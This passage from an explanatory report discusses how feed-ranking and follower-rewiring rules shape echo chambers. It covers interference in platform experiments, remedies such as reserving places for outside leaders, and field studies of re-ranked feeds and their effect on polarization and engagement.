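All these experiments assigned individuals to different feeds and compared their outcomes. The comparison assumes that a person's outcome depends only on their own feed, which statisticians call "no interference". This assumption routinely fails on social networks. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that both Facebook and LinkedIn found interference in their own experiments.

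Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* raises a problem with the chronological-feed experiment. Treated users' friends mostly kept the algorithm, so the experiment can miss the algorithm's effect on what friends pass on. Suppose Ana sees 30 posts by activists a day. The algorithm picks ten for her, and her friends pass on the other 20 after seeing them in their own feeds. If nobody had an algorithmic feed, her friends would pass on only five. Switching off only Ana's algorithm reduces her total from 30 to 20, but switching it off for everyone would reduce it to five. An experiment on Ana alone therefore captures ten of the 25 posts that the algorithm is responsible for.

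The algorithm can also affect what people write. If hostile posts spread furthest, people who want an audience have a reason to write more of them. Those posts then reach users with and without the algorithm, so comparing the two groups can't reveal the increase.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that interference and the lasting effects of past use usually bias experiments toward finding no effect, and that many null results may come from this bias. That is a good reason not to treat the Meta results as proof that algorithms are harmless. But the possibility of bias isn't evidence of a large hidden effect, because experiments would also produce null results if there were no effect.

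In a rewiring system, trials that assign individual users to a new rule could make it look safer than it is. Suppose an operator moves 1% of users, including Ana, to a rule that matches tastes more strictly. Her new leaders are closer to her tastes, but they still use the old rule, so they receive varied news and forward some of it. If everyone moved to the new rule, her leaders' sources would narrow too, and the trial would miss this effect. The operator would also learn little about segregation across the whole network.

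Trials can also overstate effects when the total number of links is fixed. Suppose a trial applies a rule to half of all users, and each of them gains two followers, taken from the other half. The two groups will then differ by an average of four followers per user, but applying the rule to everyone would leave the average unchanged.

The usual remedy is to assign the same feed to whole groups of connected people, such as everyone in a region or language community. This works best in networks that are already segregated, where few links cross between groups, so the results may not carry over to well-mixed networks. It also needs many groups. An operator who divides ten million users into 20 regions has only 20 units to compare, and ordinary differences between regions could hide all but a large effect.

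## Adjusting the rewiring rule to let outside views in

An operator who finds that rewiring has narrowed what people hear can change either the links or the feed. Wang and colleagues divide remedies similarly. Researchers have tested randomly assigned contacts and re-ranked feeds in experiments with people. The other two changes described here are mixing kinds of similarity and adjusting the rewiring rule as the network ages, which researchers have tried only in models.

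### Reserving places for outsiders

The simplest change is to reserve one of Ana's ten places for a leader picked at random, however different their tastes are from hers, and fill the other nine by the usual rule.

This differs from the random draws in the hybrid strategy of Cimini and colleagues, where a candidate replaces Ana's worst leader only if the candidate's tastes are more similar to hers. Once all ten of her leaders share her tastes, no outsider can meet that condition. A reserved place has to be exempt from it, because the outsider will usually be Ana's least similar leader and would otherwise be replaced first.

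We can use the standard simulation to roughly estimate how much a reserved place would lower Ana's approval fraction. That fraction is 0.866 under the best local hybrid, but it would be only 0.529 for stories from a randomly chosen leader. If one of her ten leaders is chosen at random and all ten supply equal shares of what she reads, her approval fraction becomes 0.9 × 0.866 + 0.1 × 0.529, or about 0.83. She would dislike about one more story in every 30. With two reserved places, her approval fraction would be about 0.80.

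The assumption of equal shares is doubtful. Matched leaders mostly forward the same stories, so the outsider might supply nearly half of the distinct stories on Ana's list. But those stories would start at the bottom, because the outsider begins with the token similarity of 0.001. A designer can fix the outsider's share by also reserving a place on the reading list, so that every tenth story Ana reads comes from the outsider. Even then, 0.83 may be too high, because random links carry stories further from their authors' tastes, which could make the matched leaders' news less suitable too.

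The outsider also has to stay for a while. Ana reads 0.15 stories per time step, so she would read one of the outsider's stories about every 67 steps. If the system replaced the outsider every ten steps, at each rewiring, she would usually read nothing from one outsider before the next arrived.

A random leader has different tastes from the user but not necessarily different opinions. If 80% of people support the new road, a supporter's reserved leader will be an opponent only one time in five. Choosing opponents deliberately would bring in more opposing views, but the system would then have to estimate and store people's opinions.

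### Randomly assigned peers

The closest test on people assigned far more than one contact in ten at random. Proma, Baten and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks*, recruited 163 people in the United States for hour-long online sessions about spending money on climate change. Each session had five rounds, and each round had three stages:

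1. Participants rated a statement on a seven-point scale and explained their rating.
2. They read three other people's answers and could revise their own rating.
3. They saw six people's answers and chose up to three people to follow.

In the "similar" condition, 82 participants read the answers of the people they followed, and the system recommended others who had answered as they did. In the randomized condition, the other 81 read the answers of one person they had chosen and two people the system had picked at random. The system also chose its recommendations at random.

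Participants in the randomized condition followed people whose ratings were on average 1.55 points from their own, compared with 1.20 in the similar condition. Proma and colleagues interpret this as greater openness to other views, but these participants also had more distant people to choose from. By a rough calculation, the available answers were about 1.82 points from participants' own in the randomized condition and 1.21 in the similar one. People's choices therefore removed a little under half of the extra distance. The distance that remained is encouraging for a designer, but it doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed.

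The random peers also didn't clearly make beliefs less rigid. Participants revised their ratings 27% of the time in the randomized condition and 23% in the similar one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The University of Rochester's *Your social media feed is built to agree with you*, which announced the published study in February 2026, makes a stronger claim, quoting Proma as saying that randomization weakens the feedback loop and makes users more open to differing views.

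The participants were also anonymous strangers who couldn't argue with one another, and most of them favored climate action. A longer trial on a real platform might produce a stronger or weaker effect.

### Mixing shared contacts with shared opinions

A system that suggests people with similar opinions can draw some of its suggestions from people who share contacts with the user. Dantas Franco and colleagues tested such mixtures in their model from 2026. The chance that a candidate becomes Ana's next contact is:

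ρ × (chance based on opinion) + (1 − ρ) × (chance based on shared contacts)

At a ρ of 0.6, opinion matching picks 60% of new contacts on average, and shared contacts determine the rest.

When opinion matching was highly selective, opinions were least extreme if ρ was between 0.5 and 0.75 and the preference for shared contacts was weak (power η below 0.4). With ρ below 0.5, the whole population settled on one side of the issue. Above 0.75, opinions became more extreme and the two camps had fewer links between them.

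A preference this weak is close to a random choice. With η at 0.4, someone who shares eight contacts with Ana is only 1.7 times as likely to be picked as someone who shares two. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making a quarter to a half of new links almost without regard to opinion, which would make this remedy a larger version of the reserved place.

The thresholds won't carry over directly to the news system, because people in the model drop contacts at random, while the news system drops the least similar leader. It would soon undo the mixture unless it protected links to the other side. The model also doesn't measure whether users like what they receive, so it can't be used to estimate how the change would affect their satisfaction.

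### Changing the rule as the network ages

The best rule may depend on how divided the network already is. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (2021) simulated several algorithms that suggest contacts. All of them strengthened echo chambers from some starting points. But two algorithms that follow links at random, personalized PageRank and SALSA, weakened echo chambers in networks already split into communities, because they mixed the communities together. An algorithm that favored similar opinions always strengthened echo chambers.

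Zhao and colleagues propose changing the recommendations as a debate develops:

| Stage | What to recommend | Reposts |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Varied posts that are still within the reader's tolerance | Show fewer |
| Camps forming, opinions dividing first | Posts by people who share contacts with the reader | No advice |
| Camps forming, links separating first | Posts with opinions close to the reader's | Encourage, to get several camps instead of two |
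| Late, links hardly changing | Posts by people who share contacts with the reader | No advice |

These proposals are inferred from runs that compared recommendation methods, but none of them tested switching between methods. Some proposals also carry risks in the same model. In runs where the network separated first, recommending by opinion made users replace disagreeing leaders about a third earlier. Zhao and colleagues advise showing more varied posts in the early stage than that method delivers, but they didn't test this.

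The late-stage advice has to come before the two camps separate completely. Once no links remain between them, nobody shares a contact with anyone on the other side, so recommendations based on shared contacts would only suggest people from a user's own camp.

A platform would also need to know which stage it is in. Zhao and colleagues use an index to tell whether links or opinions separated first, but they acknowledge that it can be calculated only after the network has stopped changing. They suggest tracking how uniform each user's surroundings are, but say that the values mean little except in comparison with other debates on the same platform. An operator monitoring its first debate would have nothing to compare them with.

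An operator could instead survey opinions regularly and track the share of links between users with the same view, adjusted for what chance would produce. If that share rises while the spread of opinions stays the same, users are separating into like-minded groups before their opinions move further apart. This order is more likely when rewiring is automatic.

Handling several debates at once is harder. An argument about the road may be just beginning while one about hunting has been stuck for years, yet the same follow links carry both. An operator can choose posts differently for each topic but can't give Ana a different set of leaders for each without redesigning the network. Stage-dependent rules are therefore easier to apply to the feed than to rewiring.

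### Changing the feed and leaving the links alone

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested five ways of choosing posts in a two-stage online experiment, which they published in full in April 2026. In the first stage, 497 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics, with six posts for and six against each claim. In the second, 995 others stated their beliefs, saw three posts on each topic and stated their beliefs again. The system chose those posts in one of five ways:

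- **Random:** any three of the 12 posts on the topic.
- **Engagement:** the posts with the most votes, up or down.
- **Personalized engagement:** the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
- **Bridging:** the posts whose upvotes were most evenly balanced between liberals and conservatives.
- **Intelligence-based:** posts that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side tended to pass over.

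Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. For these, Burton and colleagues measured consensus, or how much the spread of beliefs in a group shrank. The other three were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, which the researchers could later check for accuracy. The table shows how often a group that saw one kind of feed did better than a group that saw another. A figure above 50% means that the ranking named at the top of the column did better more often.

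| Compared with | Bridging, on consensus | Intelligence-based, on group accuracy | Intelligence-based, on individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Personalized engagement, the ranking most like those of today's platforms, did worst on all three measures. Bridging did better than it on consensus but worse than everything else, including random choice. Burton and colleagues call this partial support for bridging because their lenient standard, set in advance, only required it to beat any one alternative more than 51% of the time.

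Random choice may have done well because the pool was balanced, with as many posts for each claim as against it. Few real networks have such a pool. A random sample from Ana's leaders would have whatever slant they have.

The percentages are less certain than they look because they come from 10,000 artificial groups of 100, all drawn from the roughly 200 people who saw each kind of feed. They describe these participants well but don't show how much the results would vary with other people. The effects also varied considerably by topic, and participants gave their new beliefs right after reading.

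*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested feed changes over a much longer period, with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit taking part for up to six months around the 2024 US election. About 2,700 kept their normal feeds, and a browser extension gave the rest one of five alternatives. Some alternatives moved constructive posts up, while others added news or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties.

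Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale. Two alternatives had a significant effect on their own: promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones, and adding news from ideologically diverse sources. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones, which probably diluted the effect.

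### Can outside views backfire?

People who meet opposing views may hold their own more strongly. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2018 Twitter study by Bail and colleagues in which exposure to the other side increased polarization. A rewiring rule that reserves a place for someone with opposing views could therefore increase polarization too.

The newer experiments show little sign of backfire. In Burton and colleagues' study, the intelligence-based feed showed people posts that their opponents liked, and it produced more consensus than the bridging feed in two-thirds of comparisons. Proma and colleagues found that people tended to revise their ratings toward their peers', with a correlation of 0.31 in the randomized condition and 0.34 in the similar one. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both quantities in the correlation are measured from the person's first rating, so someone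 who misjudged that rating and then corrected it would seem to have followed their peers. Still, a strong backfire would have pushed the correlation in the opposite direction.

The studies may conflict because they differed in what people on the other side were saying. Another version of the paper by Piccardi and colleagues, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), argues that genuine political dialogue is less likely to polarize people than demagoguery. Changing only how much people see of the other side doesn't distinguish between the two.

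A designer can therefore reduce the risk by choosing outsiders like Ben, who disagrees with Ana about the road but shares her interest in football and writes politely, rather than activists who post only about the road. The system could find people like Ben by matching on taste and screening their posts for hostility. This would reduce approval less than assigning Ana a random leader, since she would enjoy the football posts, but it would do less to widen her range of topics.

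### Will users accept it, and will they stay?

On most platforms, unlike in the rewiring model, users can decline to follow a suggested account, so the remedy depends on whether they accept the suggestions. Gillani, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *Me, My Echo Chamber, and I*, recommended accounts of the opposite ideology to Twitter users who had a history of discussing politics. A week later, the users' connections were more diverse than they would otherwise have been, so at least some users must have accepted. The average political slant of the links they shared didn't change.

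Users can also accept a leader with outside views but rarely react to that leader's posts. People similarly reacted less to opposing posts in Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment. If the ranking is trained on reactions, it will push those posts down, which is another reason to reserve a place for outside views on the reading list as well as among the leaders.

Operators also worry about losing engagement. Participants in Burton and colleagues' experiment gave the personalized engagement feed the most upvotes and found its posts the most insightful, even though it did worst on consensus and accuracy. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), Lorenz-Spreen concedes that a better algorithm has little value if it drives users away.

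In longer trials on real platforms, the losses were small. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative feeds cut active use by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but raised it by 19 on X. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences, which time spent on the site wouldn't reveal.

Users may even prefer some of these feeds. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by expected engagement, another showed the newest first, and a third limited the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts. The third exposed people to less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. But it worked mainly by limiting the influence of extreme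 users rather than by adding posts from opponents, and Bluesky's users lean left. The experiment therefore shows that a feed can become less hostile without becoming less popular, but it doesn't show the same for making a feed more varied.

How Ana responds to an outsider probably depends on which of the outsider's stories reach her. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), a large field experiment on a platform, compared posts chosen by an algorithm with posts shared by users' contacts. The algorithm showed people a smaller amount of novel content, but they engaged with that novel content much more, so what they engaged with was more novel overall. "Novel" here means different from what people usually see, not opposed to their views. Still, an operator could let the reserved leader supply candidate stories and have an algorithm pick the few most likely to interest Ana, instead of passing on everything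 the leader approves.
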